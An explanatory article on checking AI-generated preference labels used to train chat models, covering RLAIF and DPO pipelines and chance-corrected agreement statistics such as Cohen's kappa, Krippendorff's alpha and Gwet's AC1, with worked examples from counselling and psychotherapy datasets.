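# Validating AI-generated preference labels against expert samples with chance-corrected agreement

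## What AI preference labels are and what it means to validate them

An AI preference label is a language model's judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of chat assistants collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these labels to train other models, since paying people to read every pair would cost far more. To check the labels, a developer often asks a few qualified people to label a small part of the dataset, then measures how often they agree with the model. Some developers report the percentage of labels that match, while others report a chance-corrected statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two labellers would reach by chance. Psychologists and content analysts developed chance-corrected statistics decades ago to compare people who sort the same material into categories.

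### One pair, from prompt to training data

*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) includes a case study in which two language models, acting as therapists, reply to the same message. The person writing says that, over one winter, years of emotional troubles turned into paranoia. They have feared that relatives meant to kill them, and have had panic attacks over the idea that they drank from a poisoned water fountain. They know these thoughts are illogical, but other symptoms make them suspect something more than anxiety. The reply marked "chosen" dwells on the person's distress, asks what the other symptoms are, and suggests looking for triggers together and trying some grounding techniques. The reply marked "rejected" thanks the person for sharing, asks the same question more briefly, and praises their awareness that the thoughts are illogical.

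A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, to be compared for quality. The preference label records which response was judged better, or that they tied. The AI labeller that produces the label consists of the language model, its prompt and its scoring rule, so a developer who rewrites the prompt has a new AI labeller even if the model stays the same.

The case study compares a finished model with GPT-4o, but its pair of replies has the same form as those in the paper's training set, PsyCoPref, so it can illustrate how that set was made. For each client message, four models drawn from a pool of 20 each write a reply. GPT-4o then scores every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles, including empathy, clarity and support for the client's autonomy, and the average is the reply's overall score. Suppose the first reply gets 5, 5, 4, 5, 5, 4 and 5, and the second 4, 3, 4, 5, 3, 3 and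 3 (invented numbers). The averages are 4.71 and 3.57. The gap of 1.14 exceeds the required full point, so the pair enters the dataset with the first reply labeled as better. A gap of 0.9 would have excluded the pair.

Other AI labellers compare the two responses directly. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) put both into one prompt and used the probabilities the model assigned to answering "1" or "2" to produce a soft label, such as 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second. Language models tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so the team ran each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. If the counselling reply got 0.8 when placed first and 0.5 when placed second, its label would be 0.65.

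The label can then enter training by way of a reward model, a model trained on preference labels to score responses. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the two counselling replies equally, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With the chosen reply two points ahead, the loss falls to 0.13. With the chosen reply two points behind, it rises to 2.13, so a wrong label pushes hardest exactly where the reward model had the order most firmly right. Once the reward model is ready, the developer trains an assistant to write responses that score well on it.

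Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the assistant from before training, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and replaces the reward in the formula above with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. This quantity measures how much more probable the response has become since training began, and the constant $\beta$ (0.1 in the counselling study) sets its scale. Training on the panic-attack pair therefore makes the first reply more probable relative to the second. DPO has no intermediate reward model that could be tested, so errors in the labels affect the assistant directly.

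### Where AI labels came from and who uses them

Anthropic published the earliest large-scale use of the method in *Constitutional AI*. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, drew one at random for each pair of responses, and asked a language model in a multiple-choice question which response fitted the principle better. They then trained a single reward model on the resulting 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness.

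That design did not show how AI labels alone would compare with human labels. Lee and colleagues at Google made that comparison in a paper first circulated in 2023, and reported broadly similar results from the two kinds of label on summaries and dialogue. Both teams called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a name Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022 by analogy with the older reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

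AI labels have since become common in published training recipes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, documents a DPO dataset with 259,922 prompts for the family's general chat model. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a GPT judge labeled 125,000 of the pairs. Another 125,000 were labeled without a judge, on the assumption that larger models write better responses. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen response, and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) attributes the field's growing reliance on AI preference data to the cost of human annotation. It is harder to tell how much companies that keep their data private rely on AI labels.

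The Olmo team first tried a newer judge and a stronger pool of models to write the responses, and the trained model got worse. They suspected that the responses had all become too good to differ much, so they made sure the pool always included weaker models and used the worst response as the rejected one. Pairs built this way should be easier to label correctly, so a high agreement figure on them would partly reflect how the team chose the pairs.

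### The usual check

A developer who wants to validate a set of AI labels generally proceeds as follows.

1. Draw a sample of pairs from the dataset, at random if the developer is careful.
2. Have experts label the sample.
3. Compare the expert labels with the AI labels, pair by pair.
4. Report a number, either the raw agreement (the share of pairs with the same label) or a chance-corrected statistic.
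5. Use the rest of the dataset unchecked.

The counselling dataset followed nearly this sequence. Two psychotherapists labelled 200 of its 36,653 pairs, their labels matched the AI labels 88.5% of the time on average, and the AI labels were judged reliable. No expert in the check saw the other 99% of the pairs, so the dataset's users depend on step 4 for everything they want to know about those pairs, and they want to know several different things.

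### Reliability, validity and generalisation

Reliability is consistency. Two therapists who read the panic-attack pair separately should usually pick the same reply, and an AI labeller should pick the same reply when the order changes. Language models tend to be consistent, at least once the developer has dealt with the order effect. A handbook chapter published by Manning gives the rule of thumb that human preference data are noisy but low in bias, while AI preference data are low in noise but high in bias. If that is right, we should expect AI labels to be consistent whether or not they are any good.

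Validity concerns whether the labels capture the quality that the developer intended. An AI labeller that always chose the longer reply would be perfectly reliable without measuring that quality. It would also match the published answer on the panic-attack pair, where the chosen reply is slightly longer. Length bias is a practical concern, and the Olmo team took steps to counter it in their own preference data. *Too Good to Be Real?* compared the qualities that language models associate with popular answers against real engagement on online platforms, and found that internally consistent AI preferences did not necessarily carry over to real answers. The AI preferences seemed to put too much weight on explicit logical presentation. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that language-model judges and human judges had substantially different preferences for long answers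 with citations, and that the differences varied by dataset. A developer therefore cannot assume that a correction for bias measured on one dataset will work on another.

Expert judgments can test validity only as far as the experts' instructions allow. The client in the example describes a fear of being poisoned and killed by relatives, and a clinician might well think that getting this person assessed matters most. Neither reply suggests an assessment, and none of the seven principles covers recognising symptoms that call for one. Zhang and colleagues had their therapists judge each pair on those same principles before giving an overall preference. High agreement is therefore decent evidence that GPT-4o applies the principles much as therapists do, but weaker evidence that replies favoured by the principles are good counselling. Zhang and colleagues claim only "strong face validity", meaning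 that the labels look right to qualified people.

The problem gets worse when the reference labels also come from a model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a language model called the "gold-standard judge" labelled about 164,000 training examples, and models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters were trained to reproduce its judgments. The experiment is well controlled, but agreement with such a judge measures how closely a model imitates it, and a bias shared by both would raise the agreement score.

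Generalisation is the step from the checked labels to the unchecked ones. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses $g(Y^{(1)},Y^{(2)} \mid X)$ for the probability that a human prefers the first response to prompt $X$, and $\tilde g$ for the probability that the AI labeller does. The developer has $n$ human-labelled pairs and a larger number $N$ of AI-labelled ones, and bias arises wherever $\tilde g$ differs from $g$. Agreement on the sample averages over all kinds of pairs, so it can be high even when $\tilde g$ is far from $g$ on one kind. Crisis and safety topics make up 529 of the 26,483 client messages behind the counselling pairs, or 2%. If the pairs follow the messages in proportion, a random sample of 200 contains about four on these topics.

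Difficult pairs are the ones to worry about most. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) had LLaMA-3.3-70B label pairs of summaries that human annotators had already given a preference and a confidence score from 1 to 9. The less confident the humans had been, the less often the model's label matched theirs. A check confined to clear-cut pairs will therefore overstate the AI labeller's agreement with humans across the full range of difficulty. Lee and colleagues, for instance, measured agreement on summaries only where the annotators had been highly confident, and the counselling dataset had dropped its close pairs before the therapists saw any. Dropping those pairs from the counselling dataset is harmless as long as the claim covers only the pairs that remain. Neither agreement figure would apply to a new batch of closely matched responses.

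### Why open-ended responses are harder

A developer can avoid most of this for some tasks. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, which followed DPO, used a different source of reward for each kind of task. For mathematics, a program compared the model's answer with a reference answer and returned 1 or 0. For code, a program ran test cases. Open-ended chat had no reference answer or test cases, so a language model scored each response between 0 and 1.

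When a question has a reference answer, as a sum does, one competent person can show that a label is wrong, and if two experts disagree, at least one has made a mistake. The counselling pair has no such answer. One therapist may prefer the first reply for its warmth while another prefers the second because it affirms the client's own insight, and both may have read carefully and applied their training well. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from an online course, describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as when judging which poem is better or which tone is kinder. On questions like these, an expert sample is a second set of judgements, made by people the developer has reason to trust more. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats human preference labels as a "noisy target" rather than ground truth. A mismatch between expert and AI labels may therefore be an AI error,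 an expert error or a real difference of opinion, and a single agreement figure does not distinguish between them.

### What it would take to certify a dataset

From here on, certifying a set of labels means supporting a stated claim about label quality in a defined dataset, with an error limit and a confidence level. For the counselling data, the claim might be that, with 95% confidence, no more than 15% of the 36,653 labels differ from the majority verdict of three licensed therapists.

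Each part of that sentence commits the developer to something. The dataset has to be a fixed list of pairs, because labels added next month, perhaps from an updated model, were not in the population sampled. The developer has to define an error by specifying whose judgement is the standard, what instructions those people follow, and how to treat ties. The developer should base the 15% limit on how much error the training can tolerate, and set it before the experts start work. The confidence level requires a sample drawn by a known random procedure, so that someone can calculate how far off the result might be by chance. A developer who also cares about crisis messages needs a separate claim for them, with enough sampled pairs to support it.

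An observed agreement of 88.5% on 200 pairs is a useful estimate, but it does not by itself set an error limit. The word "reliable" also leaves open whether the therapists' principles were the right standard for a client who fears being poisoned by their family.

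## How chance-corrected agreement is calculated

Two people who label preference pairs by tossing a coin will agree on about half of them. Some of the therapists' 88.5% agreement would therefore have occurred by chance, and the percentage alone doesn't show how much. Chance agreement is higher when both labellers favour the same label. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, a textbook discussion, describes two observers who agreed on 68% of subjects although their ratings were statistically independent. Chance alone produces 68% agreement when two labellers each use the same label 80% of the time, because both pick the common label on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and the rare one on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

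A chance-corrected statistic subtracts this expected agreement and rescales the remainder:

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the expected agreement. The denominator is the largest possible gain over chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and agreement at the chance level gives 0. Agreement below chance gives a negative value. Some statisticians write the same formula as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement.

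The well-known statistics for two labellers all use the same $p_o$ but differ in $p_e$, which depends on what their inventors assumed a labeller does when not really judging. Two tables of 100 items show how much this assumption matters. A and B can be any two labels, such as "acceptable" and "not acceptable".

| | Balanced: second labeller A | Balanced: second labeller B | Skewed: second labeller A | Skewed: second labeller B |
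|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller A | 45 | 5 | 85 | 5 |
| First labeller B | 5 | 45 | 5 | 5 |

The labellers agree on 90 items in each table. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) works through the skewed table for engineers who use language models to grade software agents.

### Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa

William Scott published pi in 1955, for content analysis. If $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of items to which the first and second labeller give label $k$, pi uses their average $\bar p_k$:

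$$p_e = \sum_k \bar p_k^{\,2}$$

Pi is based on the assumption that both labellers draw from one common pool of labels, so it doesn't matter who gave which label. In the balanced table, each label has a share of 0.5, so expected agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 and pi is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. In the skewed table, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so expected agreement rises to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and pi falls to 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

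Jacob Cohen objected in 1960 that two labellers may have different habits. His kappa keeps their label frequencies separate:

$$p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Kappa defines chance agreement as the agreement expected between two people who label independently, each at their own usual rates. In both tables the two labellers use A at the same rate, so kappa equals pi, which is 0.80 in the first table and 0.44 in the second.

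Kappa and pi give different values when the two labellers use a label at different rates. Suppose the first labeller gives A to 60 of 100 items and the second gives A to only 30. Both choose A on 25 items, only the first does on 35, only the second does on 5, and neither does on 35. Raw agreement is 0.60. Kappa's expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46, which gives a kappa of 0.26. Pi pools the frequencies to 0.45 and 0.55, so its expected agreement is 0.505, which gives a pi of 0.19. In general, pi's expected agreement exceeds kappa's by $\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{1k}-p_{2k}}{2}\right)^2$, so kappa is never lower than pi. Klaus Krippendorff, a content analyst, thought this perverse because labellers get a higher score for disagreeing about how common a label is.

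An AI labeller that calls far more replies acceptable than the experts do has a bias the developer would want to find, but kappa's formula partly allows for that bias.

### Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

With three or more labellers, raw agreement itself needs a new definition. Joseph Fleiss supplied one in 1971. Let $m$ people label each item, and let $m_{ik}$ be the number who give item $i$ the label $k$. The agreement on that item is the share of pairs of labellers who match:

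$$P_i = \frac{\sum_k m_{ik}^2 - m}{m(m-1)}$$

If two of three therapists prefer the first reply, one of the three pairs agrees, and the formula gives (4 + 1 − 3)/6 = 1/3. Averaging $P_i$ over all items gives $p_o$. Expected agreement is again the sum of squared pooled frequencies, so Fleiss' kappa, despite its name, is a generalisation of pi, and the two are equal when there are two labellers. Fleiss' kappa assumes that labellers are interchangeable, so different people may label different items, as long as every item gets the same number of labels.

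Real datasets often break that last condition, because annotators skip items or leave. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a handbook review, describes missing ratings as an important problem that people often overlook. Krippendorff's alpha copes with them. It works from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_e = \frac{\sum_{c \neq k} n_c\, n_k}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of times label $c$ appears in the data and $n$ is the total number of labels. Items with only one label are excluded. $D_o$ is the share of within-item label pairs that differ, with each item weighted by its number of labels. $D_e$ is the probability that two labels differ when drawn at random, without replacement, from all the labels pooled together.

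The skewed table has 180 As and 20 Bs. Expected disagreement is 2 × 180 × 20/(200 × 199) = 0.181 and observed disagreement is 0.10, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181 = 0.447. For the balanced table, alpha is 0.801. With two labellers and no missing labels, alpha equals pi plus $(1-\pi)/n$, where $n$ is the total number of labels. The added term is a small-sample correction that hardly matters at this size.

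Alpha also handles scores. For ordinary numbers, it weights each mismatch by the squared difference between the two values, so a 4 against a 5 counts much less than a 1 against a 5.

### Weighted kappa for ordered scores

Cohen made a similar change to kappa in 1968. If $O_{ij}$ is the observed share of items that the first labeller scores $i$ and the second scores $j$, then

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, p_{1i}\, p_{2j}}$$

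The weight $w_{ij}$ is zero for a match and grows with the size of the mismatch, usually as $|i-j|$ (linear) or $(i-j)^2$ (quadratic). The formula reduces to ordinary kappa if every mismatch has a weight of 1 or if there are only two labels.

Suppose two labellers rate 100 replies as low, middle or high. Each rates 30 low, 40 middle and 30 high, and they agree on 60 replies. Ordinary kappa is 0.39, regardless of how far apart their ratings are on the other 40. If all 40 disagreements are one step apart, linear weights give 0.52 and quadratic weights give 0.67. If all 40 are between low and high, linear weights give 0.05 and quadratic weights give −0.33.

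The choice of weights can determine whether agreement looks acceptable, so a developer should choose them before seeing the labels. In *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, Cicchetti and Fleiss concluded from simulations that weighted kappa is the right statistic for ordinal scales. They estimated that its valid use requires a minimum of 20 to 100 cases, depending on the length of the scale, compared with an earlier estimate of 200. A sample that meets this minimum can still produce a wide confidence interval.

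### Gwet's AC1

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) investigates why pi and kappa sometimes give odd results and proposes AC1 as a more stable alternative. Unlike pi and kappa, AC1 assumes that labellers are sure about some items and guess on others, and that only guesses can produce matches by luck. With $q$ labels, a guess matches with probability $1/q$.

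Nobody can observe how often labellers guess. AC1 infers it from the pooled label frequencies, on a scale that runs from 0, when everyone uses a single label, to 1, when all labels are equally common. Multiplying that share by $1/q$ gives

$$p_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k \bar p_k\,(1-\bar p_k)$$

With two labels, AC1's expected agreement is $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. In the skewed table, the inferred share of guesses is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, and half of those match by chance. Expected agreement is therefore 0.18, and AC1 is 0.72/0.82 = 0.88. In the balanced table, the inferred share is 100%, expected agreement is 0.50, and AC1 is 0.80.

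AC1's weak point is that it infers how much people guessed from how evenly their labels are split. The people here agreed on 90 items out of 100, so their 50/50 split does not mean they guessed on everything. People can also be unsure about many items and still produce a 90/10 split.

| Statistic | Balanced: expected agreement | Balanced: value | Skewed: expected agreement | Skewed: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
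| Scott's pi (and Fleiss' kappa for two labellers) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa (weighted or not) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.497 | 0.801 | 0.819 | 0.447 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.88 |

### The prevalence problem

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti's 1990 paper, "High agreement but low kappa", describes what happens to kappa in the skewed table. Kappa's denominator is the possible gain over chance agreement, which shrinks as one label becomes more common. When both labels are equally common, the possible gain is 50 percentage points, and ten mismatches remove a fifth of it. When A makes up 90% of the labels, the possible gain is only 18 points, and the same ten mismatches remove more than half of it.

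Feinstein and Cicchetti pointed out a second paradox, that for the same raw agreement, kappa can be higher when labellers differ more in how often they use a label. In the earlier table, with cells of 25, 35, 5 and 35, the labellers gave A to 60 and 30 items, and kappa was 0.26. In a table with cells of 45, 15, 25 and 15, raw agreement is still 0.60 and the labellers' counts for A are much closer, at 60 and 70, but kappa drops to 0.13.

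In a companion paper, they recommended reporting agreement separately for each label. For B, this agreement is $2d/(2d+b+c)$, where $d$ counts the items both labelled B and $b+c$ counts the mismatches. The balanced table gives 0.90 for both labels. The skewed table gives 0.94 for A and 0.50 for B, so when one labeller chose B, the other did so only half the time. These two figures are easier to interpret than either 0.44 or 0.88.

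Two papers from 2026 contain much more extreme cases. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether an assistant applies a user's remembered preference, such as drinking only hand-poured coffee, only when the situation calls for it. (These preferences are unrelated to preference labels.) Two annotators checked 200 pairs of situations, judging whether the request in each of the 400 situations was natural and answerable. One accepted 397 and the other 394, and they never rejected the same one.

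Raw agreement was 391 out of 400, or 97.75%. Expected agreement was (397 × 394 + 3 × 6)/400² = 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. AC1, using the same formula as before, would be 0.98. Lu and colleagues point out that agreement on the dominant category does not establish agreement on the exceptions.

That result depends on very few judgements. If the first annotator's three rejections had all been among the second's six, raw agreement would have been 99.25% and kappa 0.66. The study's other checks show how poorly raw agreement and kappa can track each other. The annotators agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the preference applied in a situation, with a kappa of 0.985. The benchmark is designed to split that question about evenly. They agreed on only 87.72% of 1,580 judgements about which candidate replies were acceptable, yet kappa was 0.728.

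Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, had GPT-5.2 tag consumers' health questions by urgency, purpose, topic and other properties. Two physicians reviewed the tags on 80 questions, scoring each tag from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as reasonable. To make the test harder, the team drew half the sample from questions on which GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 disagreed. Both physicians found the tag reasonable in 92% to 95% of cases, depending on the kind of tag, but kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. Rajkomar and colleagues treat the low values as a well-known artefact and see genuine consensus in the data.

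That is fair for the good tags. But the published percentages for urgency, which cover 64 questions, imply four rejections, each by one physician on a question where the other accepted the tag. The study is therefore good evidence that physicians find most of these tags reasonable, but almost no evidence that they can agree on which ones are bad.

Kappa can be low even when the rarer label appears hundreds of times. The same team compared the two language models on 4,967 questions. On whether a question needed clarification, the models agreed 92.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.17. These figures imply that at least one model flagged roughly 400 questions but both flagged only about a tenth of those, so the low kappa reflects disagreement about which questions were unclear. On the medical specialty, where many categories were in regular use, agreement was lower, at 80.6%, but kappa was much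 higher, at 0.79.

### When kappa is undefined

If both labellers use the same single label for every item, expected agreement is 1 and the formula becomes 0/0. This happened in PairPref's check of whether remembered preferences were still valid, where both annotators answered yes all 400 times. Jarmak gives the example of two automated graders that pass every submission, which makes them useless despite their perfect agreement. Kappa is correctly undefined in this case because the labels don't vary, so there is nothing to estimate it from. Pi and alpha are also undefined, but AC1 is 1.

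If one labeller gives every item the same label and the other doesn't, kappa is exactly 0, whatever the raw agreement. For example, if the first labeller always chooses A, the observed and expected agreement both equal the second labeller's share of As. In PairPref, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs as properly controlled and the other accepted 199, so kappa was 0 despite 99.5% agreement. A developer who sees a kappa of exactly 0 should check the label frequencies before concluding that anyone labelled at random.

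### Is the low value a mistake?

Statisticians disagree about how to interpret these results. In *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, Gwet lists among kappa's "many well-documented deficiencies" that it is unduly low when raters agree almost perfectly. Xie (2013) compares kappa and AC1 on two-label data, using a 1954 coefficient called S as a reference, and argues that AC1 is the better choice. S sets expected agreement at one divided by the number of labels, so it is 0.80 for both the balanced and the skewed table.

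On this view, lucky matches come from guessing, but kappa's formula treats every item as a possible guess. An annotator who recognises a plainly acceptable request is not guessing, so it seems wrong to attribute most of the 85 agreements on A to chance just because acceptable requests are common.

To make the complaint precise, suppose two labellers each get 95% of items right, whichever label is correct, and make errors independently. They will agree on 90.5% of items, whatever the mix of labels. Kappa is 0.81 if half the items are truly B, 0.45 if 5% are, and 0.14 if 1% are. AC1 rises from 0.81 to 0.89 over the same range. The labellers' skill is the same in every case, so a measure of that skill should not fall as kappa does.

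However, the labels a developer relies on do get worse when one category is rare. When only 1% of items are truly B, just 16% of each labeller's B labels are right, because most of them are mistakes on the other 99% of items. A developer who used those labels to remove unsafe replies would throw out about five good replies for every unsafe one. A kappa of 0.14 describes that situation far better than an AC1 of 0.89. Krippendorff makes the related point that if nearly every item gets the same label, the labellers have not shown that they can tell the categories apart.

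AC1 can also be high when two sets of labels are unrelated. The textbook observers with 68% agreement and independent ratings would get an AC1 of 0.53 if each used one label 80% of the time. If each used it 90% of the time, AC1 would be 0.78. Kappa would be 0 in both cases. The check should find out whether an AI labeller responds to the right features of an item, so we can't defend AC1 by assuming that labellers look at the items, even though most experts do.

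For checking AI labels, the second position seems stronger the more the rare label matters. If a dataset's users only need to know that most items are acceptable, raw agreement reported with the label frequencies is enough, and they hardly need a coefficient. If they depend on the exceptions, a high AC1 can give them unfounded confidence, because it doesn't require agreement on those items. But kappa also has a serious limitation here, since a value near zero may mean that the labellers disagree about rare items or that the sample contained almost none. The full table of counts usually shows which. Preference labels can be balanced or skewed depending on how the developer codes them, so the same dispute can arise there.

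### Bands and floors

Researchers often describe a coefficient in words using a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. They called values below 0 poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and above 0.80 almost perfect. They introduced the scale to discuss one example, neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis. They said the divisions were arbitrary and offered no data to support them. On this scale, agreement in the skewed table is moderate by kappa and almost perfect by AC1.

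Content analysts more often use Krippendorff's thresholds for alpha. They rely on data with an alpha of 0.800 or above, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard data below 0.667. Krippendorff traced the thresholds to a working policy he and his colleagues adopted for a study of television violence in 1969. The balanced table's alpha is 0.001 above the upper threshold and the skewed table's is below the lower one, although each table contains ten mismatches.

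Neither scale is based on how many wrong labels a user can tolerate. Rearranging the basic formula gives the share of mismatches as $(1-\text{coefficient})(1-p_e)$. A kappa of 0.80 allows 10 mismatches per 100 items when labels are evenly split, but only 3.6 when they are split 90/10. An AC1 of 0.80 allows 16.4 at the 90/10 split, so a developer who keeps the 0.80 minimum when switching from kappa to AC1 would accept more than four times as many mismatches.

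The number of labels also affects chance-corrected agreement. If two labellers are each 85% accurate, their errors are independent and all labels are equally common, kappa is 0.49 with two labels and 0.69 with ten. Pi is the same in this case, and alpha is nearly the same in a large sample, so equally accurate labellers fall below the 0.667 floor with two labels and above it with ten.

Some errors also do more harm than others, but unweighted coefficients count every mismatch the same. Ranking two decent counselling replies in the wrong order does little harm, while preferring a reply that overlooks a suicide risk could do a great deal. Krippendorff advised setting the minimum acceptable agreement according to the harm a mistaken conclusion would do, though people who cite his 0.80 threshold tend to leave this out. Jarmak likewise holds that no universal threshold exists, because an acceptable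 value depends on the decision, the label frequencies, the number of categories and the consequences of disagreement. She adds that reporting kappa without the label frequencies omits the quantities that determined it. For two labels and two labellers, a developer can supply them by reporting the count for each of the four label combinations.

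## Measuring agreement on pairwise preferences

A developer can record a preference by the position of the preferred reply or by the model that wrote it. If a therapist prefers the first reply to the panic-attack message, and model X wrote it, the label can be "first response" or "model X". Raw agreement is the same under both, because two labellers who prefer the same reply match either way. Kappa can differ because it depends on how often each label is used. For the same set of preferences, "first response" might make up half of the position labels while "model X" makes up nine tenths of the model labels.

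### Coding by position

Coding by position records a preference as first or second response, after the developer has randomised the order. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of pairs on which the two labellers choose the first response. Without ties, expected agreement is

$$p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

If $a = 0.5$, this becomes $0.5b + 0.5(1-b) = 0.5$, whatever the value of $b$. So if either labeller picks "first" half the time,

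$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2p_o - 1$$

Random order puts the better response first about half the time, so a labeller who judges on content will choose "first" on about half the pairs. Small departures from half barely change expected agreement. If both labellers choose "first" on 45% of pairs, it is 0.505 instead of 0.5.

| Raw agreement | Kappa, coded by position | Landis and Koch's description |
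|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.30 | fair |
| 75% | 0.50 | moderate |
| 85% | 0.70 | substantial |
| 95% | 0.90 | almost perfect |

Under this coding, chance correction only rescales accuracy, so AI labellers rank in the same order as they do by raw agreement. Krippendorff's 0.800 threshold corresponds to 90% agreement, and the therapists' 88.5% agreement with the counselling dataset would become 0.77.

Published figures fit the rule well when labels are balanced. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people chose the better of two arguments, with no option to tie. Pairs of participants agreed 56.0% of the time. The rule gives 0.12 for that rate, and the published alpha was 0.118.

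Expected agreement can stay at 0.5 even when the AI labeller favours one position. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, put 27,734 pairs in random order and compared three language models with human preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response 61.2% of the time, but expected agreement was still 0.5 because the humans chose it almost exactly half the time. Claude's 68.0% agreement with the humans therefore gives a kappa of 0.36, and GPT-5.1's 70.0% agreement gives 0.40.

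When two labels are equally common, kappa equals $2p_o - 1$, and a kappa that departs from this rule usually means that the labels were unbalanced. Readers can calculate expected agreement from the published agreement and kappa, using $p_e = (p_o - \kappa)/(1-\kappa)$. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about software, reports that human and AI panels agreed on 88.2% of comparisons between systems, with a kappa of 0.725. This gives an expected agreement of 0.57, so each panel must have given one verdict at least 57% of the time. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), AI judges comparing pairs of models agreed 78% of the time on average, but the mean Fleiss' kappa was 0.39 instead of the 0.56 the rule would give, probably because the labels recorded which model won and one model in each pair won most of the comparisons.

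### Coding by source: a psychotherapy study

Coding by source labels each preference with the model that wrote the preferred response. This is natural when comparing two models, but the label frequencies then depend on how much better one model is than the other.

In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to reply to people seeking mental health support. They surveyed 335 people with recent experience of a mental health disorder and turned 150 of the responses into patient personas, each with a background, attitudes to AI and priorities in therapy. GPT-5 played 100 of the personas during training and the other 50 during testing. For each of 600 test questions drawn from Reddit posts, the 50 test personas compared a reply from the trained model with one from its base model. Half the personas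 saw the trained model's reply first and half saw it second, and the majority verdict became GPT-5's label for that question.

Six licensed clinicians then compared the two models' replies to 100 of these questions, without knowing which model wrote which reply. The team randomised the side on which each reply appeared. On each of seven criteria, including safety and overall preference, the clinicians could choose either reply or call them equal. The reply with more votes became the majority label, and if the votes were evenly split, the label was a tie.

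The clinicians often disagreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, with "trained model", "base model" and "tie" as the three labels, was 0.184 for safety and only 0.048 for overall preference. Coding votes by source may partly explain why the second value is so low. For example, with invented vote shares of 60% for the trained model, 25% for the base model and 15% for ties, a source-coded kappa of 0.048 would correspond to a position-coded kappa of 0.14, which is still poor.

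The team next compared the judge with the clinicians' majority, leaving out tied questions. On overall preference, the judge matched the majority 70.3% of the time, while a single clinician matched the majority of the other clinicians 65.5% of the time. On safety, the figures were 71.6% for the judge and 80.0% for a clinician.

However, the judge chose the trained model on every untied question for overall preference. The clinicians' majority also chose it on 64 of them. If 64 is 70.3% of the untied questions, there were 91 untied questions, and the clinicians preferred the base model on the other 27. The values below are calculated from these counts, although Beikzadeh and colleagues also report the kappa of zero and note that AC1 stayed much higher.

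| Statistic | Expected agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AC1, coded by source | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Kappa, coded by position | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Kappa, coded by source | 0.70 | 0 |
| Scott's pi, coded by source | 0.75 | −0.17 |

The two kappas measure different things. The position-coded kappa of 0.41 shows that the judge finds the clinicians' preferred reply more often than a coin toss would, even with no information about which model wrote which reply. The source-coded kappa of 0 measures whether the judge can tell the questions on which the trained model did better from those on which it did worse. The judge missed all 27 questions on which the clinicians preferred the base model, so there is no sign that it can.

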